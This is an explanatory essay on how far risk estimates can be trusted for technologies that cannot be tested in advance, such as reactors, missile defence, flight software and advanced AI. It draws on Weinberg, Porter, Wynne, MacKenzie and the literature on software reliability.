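# Grounds for trusting forecasts and risk estimates of technologies that cannot be tested in advance

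## What does it mean that a technology cannot be tested in advance?

People have to make decisions about some technologies before anyone has observed how often they fail. Governments license types of nuclear reactor that have never had a serious accident and buy missile interceptors that have never been used against a real attack. Legislators are now debating artificial intelligence (AI) systems more capable than any that exist. Someone usually gives a numerical estimate of the risk, such as the chance of a meltdown per year, and others have to decide how much to trust it.

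Risk estimates for ordinary products can come from counting failures. In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) gives the example of a car's airbag. One can learn how often it fails to open in a collision by counting the failures in the accident records for that make of car. Such a count is direct evidence because it covers observed successes and failures of the system itself, in the conditions in which people will use it. A new model has no such records. Hansson would accept the old model's figures if the design has hardly changed, but he warns against using them if it has changed much.

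"Untestable" is shorthand, because engineers test nearly all of these technologies extensively. Reactor builders have failure statistics for many components, but they lack direct evidence of how often a whole plant melts down. The evidence on nuclear war has a similar gap. According to the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), estimates of the immediate physical damage draw on nuclear physics, past experience and data from test explosions. But no country has detonated a nuclear weapon in conflict since 1945, so there is no comparable record for estimating the chance that a war begins.

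### Why the decisive test is missing

The simplest reason a technology cannot be tested in advance is that the failure is too rare. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the American nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg gave one in ten million per reactor per year as a typical calculated probability of a catastrophic accident. Checking it by observation, he wrote, would require building about 1,000 reactors and running them for 10,000 years. Over those ten million reactor-years, the estimate implies just one accident. Software that flies an airliner is hard to test for the same reason, because it must fail so rarely that no affordable test programme would run long enough to confirm the failure rate.

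Sometimes a technology cannot be tested in advance because the test would itself be a disaster. Nobody can start a series of nuclear wars to see how many stay limited, and nobody would melt down a full-size reactor beside a town to check the evacuation plan.

In other cases people can run trials, but not in the conditions that matter. Weinberg pointed out that unless engineers build a full-scale prototype and test it exactly as it will be used, they are extrapolating. They build prototypes of jet engines but not of the Aswan Dam, and since such structures may serve for a hundred years, waiting for a prototype's weaknesses to appear would make little sense. The problem is worse for missile defence. Its builders can fire interceptors at practice targets, but in a war the enemy chooses the number of missiles, the timing and the decoys, and has every reason to choose something the tests left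 out.

Some systems cannot be tested because they do not exist yet. Researchers can test today's AI systems, but to draw conclusions about much more capable successors, they must argue that the results carry over, and that is usually what people dispute.

Ageing nuclear weapons fit none of these descriptions. Test explosions are possible, and the United States carried out more than a thousand before it stopped in 1992. The evidence is missing because of a policy, which a government could reverse. The Space Shuttle is a still milder case. Every launch added direct evidence, but there was no launch record before the first one in 1981, and the programme made only 135 flights, two of which killed their crews.

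| Case | What lacks direct evidence | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Flight software | The failure rate in service | Failures are too rare to observe |
| Nuclear reactors | The rate of meltdowns for a given type | Meltdowns are too rare, and a deliberate one would be a disaster; a new design has no operating history |
| Missile defence | Success against a real attack | No trial reproduces an enemy's choices; a real nuclear attack would be the disaster |
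| Nuclear war | The chance that one begins | The trial would be the disaster |
| Nuclear weapons no longer exploded | Whether an ageing weapon still works as designed | Governments have given up the test |
| Space Shuttle | The chance of losing a vehicle, above all in the early years | There were few flights, and ground tests reproduce only parts of one |
| Advanced AI | Harm from systems more capable than today's | The system does not exist; for the worst harms a trial would be the disaster; tests may not match real use |

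The reasons a technology cannot be tested in advance differ in how long they last. If the system has not been built, evidence starts to arrive once somebody builds it, though perhaps too late for the decision at hand. If the problem is that failures are rare, more years of operation help a little. Hansson wrote in 2005, after half a century of nuclear power, that there had still been too few severe reactor accidents to estimate their probability, and that most reactor types in use had never had a serious one. If a test would itself be the disaster, waiting for evidence means waiting for the disaster to happen.

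### Trans-science

Weinberg called questions of this sort trans-scientific, meaning questions of fact that scientists can state in the language of science but cannot answer. In his best-known example, experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, close to the yearly exposure that standard-setting bodies of the time accepted for the public, should raise the rate by half a per cent. To confirm this rise directly with the usual 95 per cent confidence, an experimenter would need about eight billion mice. Even 60 per cent confidence would require 195 million, which is also impractical.

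Expense is the obstacle in the cases of the mice and the reactors. Weinberg also used the word for two obstacles that money would not remove. The first is that individual people vary too much for anyone to predict them as a physicist predicts a trajectory. His example was President Kennedy, who had to guess what Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis. The second is that some questions depend on values, such as which branch of science most deserves support. A single technology can raise all of these obstacles at once. The chance of nuclear war depends on how a few leaders behave under pressure, and no experiment can settle how much of that chance is tolerable, because that is a question of value.

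A single technical discussion can contain both scientific and trans-scientific questions. Weinberg said that all would agree that if every safety rod in a boiling-water reactor failed just as the turbine tripped, the result would be a catastrophe unless the plant had further counter-measures. Whether all the rods can ever fail together is trans-scientific. Everyone who had studied the question thought the probability extremely small, but some experts called the event incredible and others, equally qualified, refused to.

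A letter to *Minerva*, the journal that published Weinberg's essay, accepted the idea but complained that he had confused questions science can never answer with questions it cannot answer yet. The complaint is fair, and it matters most for future technologies, because a question that cannot be answered today may be routine once the machine is running. Weinberg did acknowledge that the limits of what science can answer can shift. He also noted that the dispute over radiation from normally working reactors eased when manufacturers learned to build plants that emitted a hundredth or less of the permitted dose, which was so close to zero that the unanswerable question lost much of its importance.

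Weinberg mainly demanded that scientists state the limits of what their science can establish. When John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin quarrelled with most nuclear scientists over low-level radiation, neither side was quite willing to say that the question could not be resolved. He favoured formal hearings, in which opponents cross-examine each other, for the parts of a dispute that science cannot settle. The weakness of this approach is that someone must first decide which parts those are, and Weinberg conceded that experts often disagree about how far their own expertise reaches.

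### What the number means

"One in ten million per year" can be a frequency, the share of repeated trials in which something happens, or a degree of belief, a measure of how confident someone is. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick (1981) proposed to reserve the word "probability" for degree of belief and used frequency to set its scale. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence you would have of drawing a number no higher than 632 if you were blindfolded and picked one coupon from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. If you say that your horse has a probability of 0.632 of winning tomorrow, I know how confident you are, even though the race will happen only once.

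Degrees of belief depend on what a person knows. Kaplan and Garrick describe a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in carried no risk, and anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Such probabilities are still not arbitrary. Kaplan and Garrick quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two reasoners with exactly the same background knowledge must assign the same probability. But experts on an untested technology seldom have exactly the same knowledge, and Jaynes's rule gives an outsider no way to tell whose knowledge is better.

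A purely frequency-based definition of probability works poorly for anything new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out that if probability is simply the share of actual outcomes, a coin that is never tossed has no probability of landing heads, and a coin tossed once has a probability of either 0 or 1. A reactor design that has never been built has no outcomes to count either. One can borrow a frequency from a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the probability for a new one, but there are many such sets. A man's chance of living to 80 differs according to whether one counts him among males or among non-smokers. Similarly, the new reactor belongs with all reactors, all water-cooled reactors and all reactors of recent design, and each group's record may give a different figure.

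So most estimates for untested technologies are degrees of belief, however they are presented. Kaplan and Garrick see no harm in this, writing that when data are short, "there is nothing else one can do but use probability". Hansson warns of a "tuxedo syndrome" in which risk analysts act as if they were at a roulette table, where the odds are known, when they are more like an explorer entering a jungle that may hold unknown dangerous species. A person can always state a degree of belief, and doing so makes disagreements easier to locate. But the figure looks the same whether it is based on a casino's records or a hunch, and Hansson worries that people who receive it will think they know the size of a danger when they do not.

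Engineers make a related distinction between chance variation, which they call aleatory uncertainty, and lack of knowledge, which they call epistemic uncertainty. The National Academies use the example of a detector that sometimes falsely signals a nuclear attack. Even if its operators know the rate of false alarms well, whether one occurs today is a matter of chance. If they don't know the rate, that uncertainty is epistemic, and research can refine their estimate. Research may also make them less certain by revealing a source of error no one had considered.

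The line between chance variation and ignorance is not firm. Li, in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, describes chance variation as what remains however much data one collects. For Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, whether an uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on whether the modeller sees a way to reduce it. On either account, the uncertainty about an untested technology is mostly ignorance. If its risk is put at one in ten million, the larger doubt is whether that rate is even roughly right.

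A forecast is also different from a risk estimate. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, and the event may be welcome. A risk estimate is the estimated probability or frequency of a specified harm. Kaplan and Garrick describe an heir who does not yet know whether he will receive one million dollars or two. He is uncertain, but he faces no risk. They also tie risk to a course of action, so the analyst asks what can go wrong if people take it, how likely that is, and what would follow. A claim that AI systems will reach some level of skill by 2030 is a forecast. An estimate of the chance that such a system, released under given safeguards, causes a given disaster is a risk estimate. It may depend on the forecast, but it is much harder to check, because the forecast can be checked in 2030, while the disaster may never happen.

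### Accepting a number and having reason to

Rule-based credibility is trust given to a number because it came from a fixed, public procedure that others can repeat and check. The airbag figure has this kind of credibility because anyone who doubts it can recount the accident records. The historian Theodore Porter has traced how officials came to rely on such procedures. Judgement-based credibility is trust given to an estimate because of the training, experience or record of the people who made it. Hansson imagines experts who have studied a new therapeutic micro-organism and who put the chance that it mutates and becomes virulent at one in 100 million. A minister who receives their report cannot rework the figure, so if she accepts it, she does so because she trusts the experts.

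Trust in experts can rest on weak evidence. In *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg returned to trans-scientific questions as they arise in lawsuits over injuries from low-level exposure to a hazard. Each side brings scientists whose credentials it regards as impeccable, and the science cannot settle which of them is right. Weinberg thought a court was justified in judging them as it would any other witness, by their past record, their general demeanour and whether their testimony is consistent. That may be the best a judge can do, but it is odd to judge what a small dose of radiation does to the body partly by a scientist's manner on the stand.

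Most real estimates mix the two kinds of credibility. To calculate the chance of a reactor accident, analysts draw a tree of the component failures that could lead to one and combine their probabilities. Many of the component figures come from tests, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic. But engineers decide which branches to draw, and as Weinberg observed, they have no proof that they have thought of every way the plant could fail. Expert judgement can also be made to follow formal rules. In a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory volume on the risk of nuclear war, Jane Booker notes that experts may be the only source of information about events never yet seen, and she discusses formal methods for questioning them that are meant to limit bias. Hansson thinks it essential to keep values that come from experts' estimates apart from values that come from observed frequencies, a distinction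 that a single final figure hides.

Institutions, habits and politics can explain why people accept an estimate, but whether they have good reason to accept it depends on the evidence. Weinberg's account of containment shells, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material after an accident, illustrates the difference. Soviet engineers long built pressurised-water reactors without shells because they considered the primary systems so rugged that the accident in question was incredible. American reactors had them. Weinberg attributed the difference partly to an influential American safety committee and partly to the public's access to the debate, which Soviet citizens did not have. Neither explanation concerns how likely a Soviet reactor was to fail. The Soviet engineers' judgement would not have been enough to justify leaving out the shells in the United States, and they later changed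 their minds and added them.

John Downer writes in *Disowning Fukushima* (2013) that democratic states have long based nuclear policy on the belief that experts can calculate the probability of a catastrophic accident objectively and accurately, and that the 2011 meltdowns in Japan lend weight to the social scientists who doubt it. The belief isn't true just because many officials hold it, but it would be just as careless to dismiss every such calculation because one failed. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer compares airliners and reactors. Regulators depend on calculated reliability for both, but he concludes that we can know how safe airliners are and not how safe reactors are.

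## Why do numbers and fixed rules carry authority?

Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and experts turn to calculation and explicit rules when outsiders distrust them, because following a rule protects them from the charge of deciding arbitrarily. People whose position is secure can rely on their own discretion instead.

Porter (1996) points out in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* that social and biological scientists adopted formal statistical tests before physicists did. This counts against the more familiar explanation that other fields copied physics because physics worked, though Porter doesn't reject it outright. Parapsychologists, who study claims such as telepathy, were among the first psychologists to use the tests, because their claims were so suspect that they needed any evidence of objectivity they could find. American drug regulators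 also wanted objective tools, because their field was so contested that it was hard to tell judgement from arbitrariness.

Porter compares such rules to a tax code. If a government asked citizens to pay their fair share, they would plead hardship or point to the good they already do. Experts could decide what each person owes, and Porter allows that they might do it better than the rules. But their decisions would vary from place to place, and taxpayers would soon suspect them of abusing their power. A fixed code is cruder, but it leaves the tax office less room to favour anyone. It also leads accountants to look for loopholes and the authorities to write more rules to close them.

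### Who has to calculate

Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The Corps justified its projects by cost-benefit analysis, which compares a project's cost with the money value assigned to its expected benefits. Early in the twentieth century, according to Porter's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people usually accepted the Corps's numbers on its authority alone, so there was little need to standardise the methods. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and asked few questions.

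In 1936 Congress made the comparison law, requiring the Corps to find that benefits exceeded costs before a flood-control project could go ahead. Growing spending on water projects mattered as much as the law, because it brought stronger opposition. Electricity companies objected to power from public dams, and railways objected to canals. Both sent representatives to the congressional hearings, where they made the Corps explain how it had sampled its data, how much freight it expected on a waterway and what interest rate it had assumed. They rarely won, but Porter thinks their questions made it very difficult for the Corps to defend its use of discretion.

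A fixed rule could not settle a dispute between agencies that calculated benefits differently, as happened over a large dam on California's Kings River. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, a rival agency that built irrigation dams, both wanted to build it. A presidential directive gave the job to the Corps if the main benefit was flood control and to the Bureau if it was irrigation, but each agency had its own cost-benefit method, and the two methods gave contradictory results. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight lasted more than a decade. Uniform methods came later, under the supervision of the federal budget office, and the agencies increasingly hired academic economists to apply them.

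French state engineers, who planned roads, canals and railways, belonged to an elite corps with more secure standing. They also calculated the costs and benefits of projects, but in Porter's account they used the results to inform their judgement rather than binding themselves to a formula. The Corner House's *Cost-Benefit Analysis* similarly argues that politicians and rival agencies could challenge the judgement of American technocrats more easily than that of their French or British counterparts. The difference is one of degree, since the French engineers who advised on railway funding were also under strong political pressure, according to Surfing Complexity's *Book review* (2024), a reader's account of Porter.

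Britain's actuaries are a more surprising case because their trade was calculation. An actuary works out what premiums a life insurer must charge and how much money it must hold in reserve. When the Victorian authorities tried to impose standard accounts, the actuaries resisted, arguing that the figures meant little without the judgement of an experienced practitioner. They largely got their way. American accountants made a similar case in the 1920s and 1930s, warning that standardised numbers often mislead, but they lost and had to set up their own standards board to stop a government agency from dictating everything to them. Both professions were good with numbers, so skill cannot explain why only the actuaries kept their discretion. Porter argues that the American accountants were in a weaker position, and that courts and regulators did not trust them to interpret what they had counted.

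This argument risks being circular, because Porter suggests defining an elite as the people entitled to use discretion in public matters, which makes it trivially true that elites rely on discretion. The history of the Corps partly avoids the problem, because the same agency began to spell out its methods when its opponents grew stronger. But its budget was also growing, which would have been a reason for more careful accounting even without hostile railways.

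Discretion can also fail badly. *In Numbers We Trust*, an *Issues in Science and Technology* review of Porter's book, attributes Britain's "mad cow" epidemic largely to government complacency, including a failure to create a database of affected cattle and herds.

### Rules, communities and trained judgement

Porter distinguishes mechanical objectivity, which people seek by following explicit rules, from disciplinary objectivity, which they credit to the agreement of a trusted expert community. In his example, high-energy physicists depend less on rules than one might expect because they know one another's work well enough to settle a good deal through personal trust. This suits a small group, but legislators and judges are outside it. Porter describes quantification as a "technology of distance" because strangers can use a number without knowing the person who produced it.

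Agreement within one discipline is little help when experts in several disciplines claim authority over the subject. Rebecca Slayton has shown, for example, that physicists and computer scientists judged missile defence by different standards.

*The Image of Objectivity* (Daston and Galison, 1992) describes a related ideal in scientific pictures, called "mechanical objectivity". From the mid-nineteenth century, scientists who made atlases of bodies, plants or crystals tried to keep their own expectations out of the images. They valued photographs and self-recording instruments because a machine could not adjust an image to fit a theory. Some took this self-restraint very far. *Scientific Forms of Sight* (Galison, 2014) describes how the physiologist Otto Funke drew crystals as they appeared under his microscope, including a yellow tinge at the edge of the picture that he knew came from the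 lens.

By the twentieth century many scientists found this too restrictive, and they adopted what Daston and Galison call trained judgement. Experts who had learned by apprenticeship to read a kind of image could now alter it to bring out what mattered. In the 1960s the radiologists Gerhart Schwartz and Charles Golthamer argued in an atlas of skull X-rays that an exact reproduction could leave a critical lesion invisible against its background. Robert Howard and his colleagues, who mapped the sun's magnetic fields, said openly that they needed a certain "subjectivity" to remove errors their instruments had introduced. A review of Daston and Galison's later book on the subject in American Scientist (2008) mentions that people still preferred to draw maps of the moon's surface by hand.

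Risk analysts face the same choice. An analyst who keeps to the prescribed formula although she knows that one of its terms is wrong is doing what Funke did with the yellow tinge. If she corrects the term by judgement, the estimate may improve, but outsiders have to trust her. A radiologist can learn from her mistakes, because surgery sometimes shows whether there was a tumour. Someone who judges the chance of a meltdown in a new type of reactor gets almost no such feedback, so it is harder to know whether her confidence comes from trained judgement.

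### Confidence at one remove

The sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how Americans came to believe figures for the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The missiles had flown many tests, but never along the routes they would take in a war. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) examines how close knowledge of a technology affects people's confidence in it. MacKenzie calls it an oversimplification to expect that those closest to a technology will be the most confident in it and those who know nothing about it will be the most fearful.

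His alternative is a graph that plots a person's uncertainty against their distance from the work that produced the knowledge. The engineers and analysts who produce an accuracy figure are fairly uncertain, because they know which tests went into it and what they had to assume. Officers and officials one step away, who are committed to the missile programme and receive only the finished figure, are the least uncertain. This dip in the curve is the trough. Uncertainty rises again among people who distrust the institutions involved or favour a rival technology.

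People at the far end are not necessarily better informed than the loyal users. Barry Goldwater, who ran for president in 1964, had long been sceptical of missiles and made their accuracy a campaign issue. Others used doubts about accuracy to argue for manned bombers, larger warheads and cancelling the MX missile. These conclusions conflict, so the doubts cannot have led people to all of them.

The trough is easier to understand if one follows a single number from its producers to its users. In a working paper on hazardous waste, Wynne (1984), in *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, tells how Massachusetts got its official figure for the waste its industry produced:

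- In 1976 consultants telephoned a selection of firms, and 446 plants gave figures that were usually a manager's best guess. The consultants scaled these up by number of employees and arrived at 37.57 million gallons a year. They admitted that they had no evidence that waste rises in proportion to employees, and thought the result probably right to within a factor of two.
- In 1979 a second firm applied the same method to the same raw data and got 49.2 million gallons. It added a high estimate of 84.9 million on the assumption that new water-treatment programmes would produce more sludge.
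- The state published the range as 200,000 to 350,000 tons, converting gallons to tons as if all the waste were as dense as water. Sludge and solid waste can be several times heavier.

Supporters of a state programme to control hazardous waste then cited the tonnage with little mention of its uncertainties. This could happen without anyone lying, because the first consultants stated their doubts but a later reader saw only a range in tons.

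Many Space Shuttle managers were likewise more confident in the vehicle than the engineers who worked on it were. MacKenzie's curve is only schematic, and it does not show that producers are always right to doubt. But it does mean that an official's confidence in a number adds little to the evidence for it if the official has seen only the final figure.

### Judgement inside the rules

A fixed procedure has advantages for someone assessing a dangerous technology. If two companies apply for a licence, it requires the regulator to treat them alike, and the company that loses can repeat the calculation and look for a mistake. The regulator can also defend the decision in public with reasons that don't depend on who made it. The main objection is that someone must decide what to count before the procedure can start, and a reader who sees only the final number cannot tell what they decided.

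Risk analyses of liquefied gas terminals show how much depends on such decisions. Wynne discusses Mandl and Lathrop's comparison of fifteen analyses for terminals in four countries. Across the sites, the estimated risk of an accident that killed ten or more people varied by a factor of 100 million. Some of this variation could reflect real differences between the sites, but three reports on a single proposed site, Point Conception in California, differed by a factor of 10,000.

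The analysts made different choices at almost every step, so their reports would have disagreed even if all the arithmetic had been correct. Some included ships that collided or ran aground, while others considered only ruptured storage tanks. None considered sabotage. For a typical layout of six tanks, one study took 15 per cent of one tank's contents as a credible spill, and others took at least a full tank. Some assumed that only the blast would kill people, and others that the heat would. Five of the studies didn't mention uncertainty.

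Wynne thinks people too often treat disagreements about where a system begins and ends as mere imprecision. More data may help analysts who are unsure how often a component fails, but no measurement will settle what the system includes. His example is the 1977 Windscale inquiry into a proposed nuclear fuel reprocessing plant in England. The chairman, the industry and the government agencies considered only the risk of that plant. The objectors believed the plant would create momentum for more nuclear development, including a trade in plutonium, and wanted to count those risks too. Wynne considers both positions reasonable. Officials could put off the wider question because they expected to have a say in later decisions, whereas the objectors had been shut out in the past and expected to be shut out again. The chairman dismissed the wider question as emotive.

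Some choices of boundary, however, are mistakes. In the late 1970s a British government committee reviewed the weedkiller 2,4,5-T and concluded from the scientific literature that farmers could go on using it. The farm workers' union collected reports of harm, which the committee rejected as unscientific. Under pressure, the committee later added that the chemical was safe if made, distributed and used properly. But drums often arrived with the labels defaced or missing, and workers often could not refuse to spray in the wrong weather or with defective protective equipment. The workers' definition of the technology was better than the committee's for judging the danger to workers, because it covered the conditions in which they used the chemical. This is so even if, as Wynne holds, no single definition of a technology is the objective one.

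Wynne concludes that the authority of formal risk assessment is fragile. Officials present the result as an objective finding, so their opponents can damage it just by showing that the analysts made choices. He cites the controversy over the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American calculation of reactor risks, as evidence of how many choices there are. Officials adopt formal methods because people distrust them, as Porter argues, but distrustful people are also the most likely to search those methods for hidden judgement. Wynne wants governments to keep formal assessment but put less effort into reducing technical uncertainty and more into negotiation between groups that define the problem differently.

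A defender of rules can reply that hidden judgement is easier to find in a written procedure than in a person. The railways could attack the Corps's freight forecasts because the Corps had to produce them. Mandl and Lathrop could trace part of the disagreement over gas terminals to the assumed size of a spill because the analysts had written that assumption down. They could not have done this if an eminent engineer had simply declared the terminal safe.

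This seems right for choices that analysts record, but it doesn't help much with a danger that never occurred to them. Someone also has to look for questionable assumptions. Electricity companies and railways could pay people who understood power demand and freight, and the farm workers had a union, but the neighbours of a proposed plant may have neither the money for experts nor an organisation behind them. And finding a questionable assumption doesn't mean that anyone will change it, as the objectors at Windscale discovered.

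### Why people accept a number and whether it is right

A calculation made for political reasons can still be correct, so these histories are not in themselves evidence against numbers. Even if the Corps calculated benefits to fend off the railways, its figures could be right. Porter writes that he is not calling modern methods of quantification "evil or false".

The sociological explanation for why numbers carry authority doesn't show that they are accurate either. Porter's officials needed procedures that would look fair to outsiders, but a fair procedure can be consistently wrong. If every agency had used the same inflated forecast of freight, they would all have agreed on the benefits of a canal, and no applicant could have complained of favouritism. Galison (2015) makes a similar point about scientific images, where the ambition to restrain oneself could conflict with accuracy and even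 truth. Funke's yellow edges were objective in Galison's sense even though they did not exist.

Readers can use the histories to decide what to check. If an agency needed a benefit-cost ratio above one to get its dam, it makes sense to check the assumptions that pushed the ratio up. If a figure has passed through several offices, it makes sense to ask the people who produced it what they left out. These checks may or may not uncover an error. People could learn whether the Corps had forecast a canal's freight correctly only by counting the barges after the canal opened.

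## How much can a clean test record prove?

Testers of flight software have only a record of tests in which nothing went wrong, and they must decide how much it proves. They can't check the software by waiting for it to fail, as one can check a freight forecast by waiting for the barges to arrive.

A system whose failure could destroy the aircraft must usually have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, don't think this is unreasonably strict. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure, and each airliner has many critical systems.

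### Three billion hours

Software does not wear out, but it can still have a failure rate. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, explain that a faulty program fails whenever certain circumstances arise, and nobody knows when a flight will next produce them. Suppose a program receives K inputs an hour, and each has the same small chance p of triggering a fault. The failure rate r is then K × p per hour, and the chance of running for t hours without a failure is very nearly e^(−rt).

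If the true failure rate is one in a billion per hour, a test of a billion hours has a 37 per cent chance (e^(−1)) of passing without a failure. A clean run of that length is therefore weak evidence that the rate is any lower. To bring the chance down to 5 per cent, the rate multiplied by the length of the test must equal about 3, so the test must last three billion hours, or roughly 342,000 years. Dividing three by any hourly failure rate gives the number of failure-free hours needed to rule out that rate at the same 5 per cent level.

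| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed for 95 per cent confidence | Time with one copy running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

"95 per cent confidence" here means that software that fails once in a billion hours, or more often, would pass the three-billion-hour test at most 5 per cent of the time. The probability that the tested software is good enough also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test, so it need not be 95 per cent.

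Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a first failure. They used a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in ten billion hours. The expected wait is over 1.1 million years with one copy of the system running and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they note that cost rarely allows more than ten. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the rate, so a useful test would have to run longer.

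A clean test record can support modest claims about reliability. A reactor's emergency shutdown system acts only when something else has gone wrong, so engineers count its failures per demand instead of per hour. According to Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, it takes about 4,600 failure-free demands to have 99 per cent confidence that such a system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, and about 46,000 for once in 10,000. Testers ran a test of the larger size on the software that protects the Sizewell B reactor in England.

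### Finding and fixing faults

When a program fails, testers look for the fault, correct it and start again, and the intervals between failures usually get longer. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and extend it to estimate how reliable the latest version is. One might hope that these models need much less testing because they use the whole history of debugging.

Butler and Finelli tried a model of this kind on six programs from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after programmers removed its first bug, and on fewer than one in 1,000 after they removed the sixth. If it took ten inputs a second, the requirement would allow about three failures in a million billion inputs. The model's curve reaches that rate once 23 bugs are removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Finding the last bug in each of the other programs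 would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. For the first program, the model shortens the wait by a factor of little more than three, and only if the curve keeps its shape far beyond the data.

Testers find the frequent faults first, so the remaining faults are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A better reliability model would not help much, because the evidence itself is limited.

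Corrections can also make a program worse, with no limit on how much. Littlewood considers this the most serious objection to using growth models for safety-critical software, even when the required reliability is modest. He writes that the cautious course is to treat a corrected program as a new one and count only the failure-free running since the last correction. The tester must then use the zero-failure calculation again.

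### What one believed beforehand

Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no idea what to expect, they use a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, each rate r keeps a weight proportional to e^(−rt₀), since high rates would probably have shown themselves. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over these weights gives

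t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for that long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of running for another million. To put the chance of failure in the next hour at one in a billion, we would need about a billion hours without a failure. The earlier method required three billion, so the two agree to within an order of magnitude.

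The uniform prior treats a rate of a thousand failures an hour as just as plausible as a rate of one in a thousand years, which is too pessimistic for software written by a competent team. Littlewood and Strigini admit that the prior is rather unrealistic, so they ask what an observer would have to believe before the test to conclude, after 1,000 hours without failure, that a program has a 50 per cent chance of running for a million hours without failure. In one of their examples, the observer must already put that chance at about 46 per cent, so the test raises it by only about four percentage points.

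Strong prior confidence might be reasonable if it had good grounds, such as the record of the method that produced the software. But if a method has met the requirement in all of n past projects, and we started out knowing nothing about how good it was, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next product still has a one-in-twelve chance of falling short. Few developers could show even that record, because they would first have to establish that each of the ten products had a failure rate too low to measure.

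### Tests that resemble use

All of these calculations assume that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet in service, that the failure rate stays constant, that nobody changes the program afterwards, and that the testers notice every failure. The first assumption is usually the hardest to satisfy. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that no one knows how to convert a reliability measured in one environment into a figure for another.

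Engineers can sometimes get round this problem with physical structures by testing them under harsher conditions than they will face. If a beam holds twice the expected load, it will very probably hold the expected load. Software has no general equivalent of load. It fails on particular combinations of events, and handling one input correctly is little guarantee that it will handle a very similar one correctly.

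When the Sizewell B software was up for approval, its tests were intensive but not statistically representative of real emergencies, so the experts could not estimate a failure rate from them. They considered the tests alongside other checks on the code and, according to Littlewood, agreed that the evidence supported a claim of one failure in 1,000 demands, but not the original claim of one in 10,000. The plant's engineers then re-examined the wider safety argument and found that the weaker figure was sufficient.

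Cheaper computing has made long tests easier without removing the problem. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a retrospective, notes that engineers can now simulate very extensive testing. The doubt then shifts to whether the simulation gives the program realistic inputs and whether the checking program judges its answers correctly. If the checking program misses one wrong answer in a million, a billion clean results may be very weak evidence that the program is reliable.

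### Required practices in place of a number

Littlewood and Strigini reported in 1993 that the one-in-a-billion requirement for aircraft excluded software faults. DO-178B, the certification guidelines for aircraft software, explains why. It describes a search for ways to estimate the probability of errors left in finished software, which found no existing method whose results could be trusted enough for certification. The guidelines therefore set no numerical requirement and instead specified working practices and documentation for developers to follow.

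Littlewood and Strigini unkindly summed up this position as saying that a product must have a very low failure probability, nobody can prove that it does, and so regulators will use some other, insufficient method. They later recalled that some people thought this summary was a caricature.

There is a good case for the drafters' decision not to require a number. If no one can measure a failure rate of one in a billion, developers who were required to give one would produce a figure anyway. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respect think that estimating probabilities for design faults wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Regulators had also long certified hardware by estimating only physical breakdowns. They assumed that the design was sound, which was often reasonable for simple designs. Others have since used Littlewood and Strigini's argument to defend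 the guidelines, saying it was right not to ask for a number that nobody can demonstrate.

The less charitable reading is that regulators turned to checking compliance because they could not check safety. Littlewood writes that no one denies good practice is necessary, but that there is no evidence it is sufficient for a failure rate of one in a billion. A similar problem affects IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related control systems, which advises stricter practices for more critical software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard recommends statistical testing, although it also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini found it astonishing that users of the standard still did not agree on what they could claim by following it. No one had systematically collected evidence on questions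 such as how often a "proved" property of a program turns out to be false.

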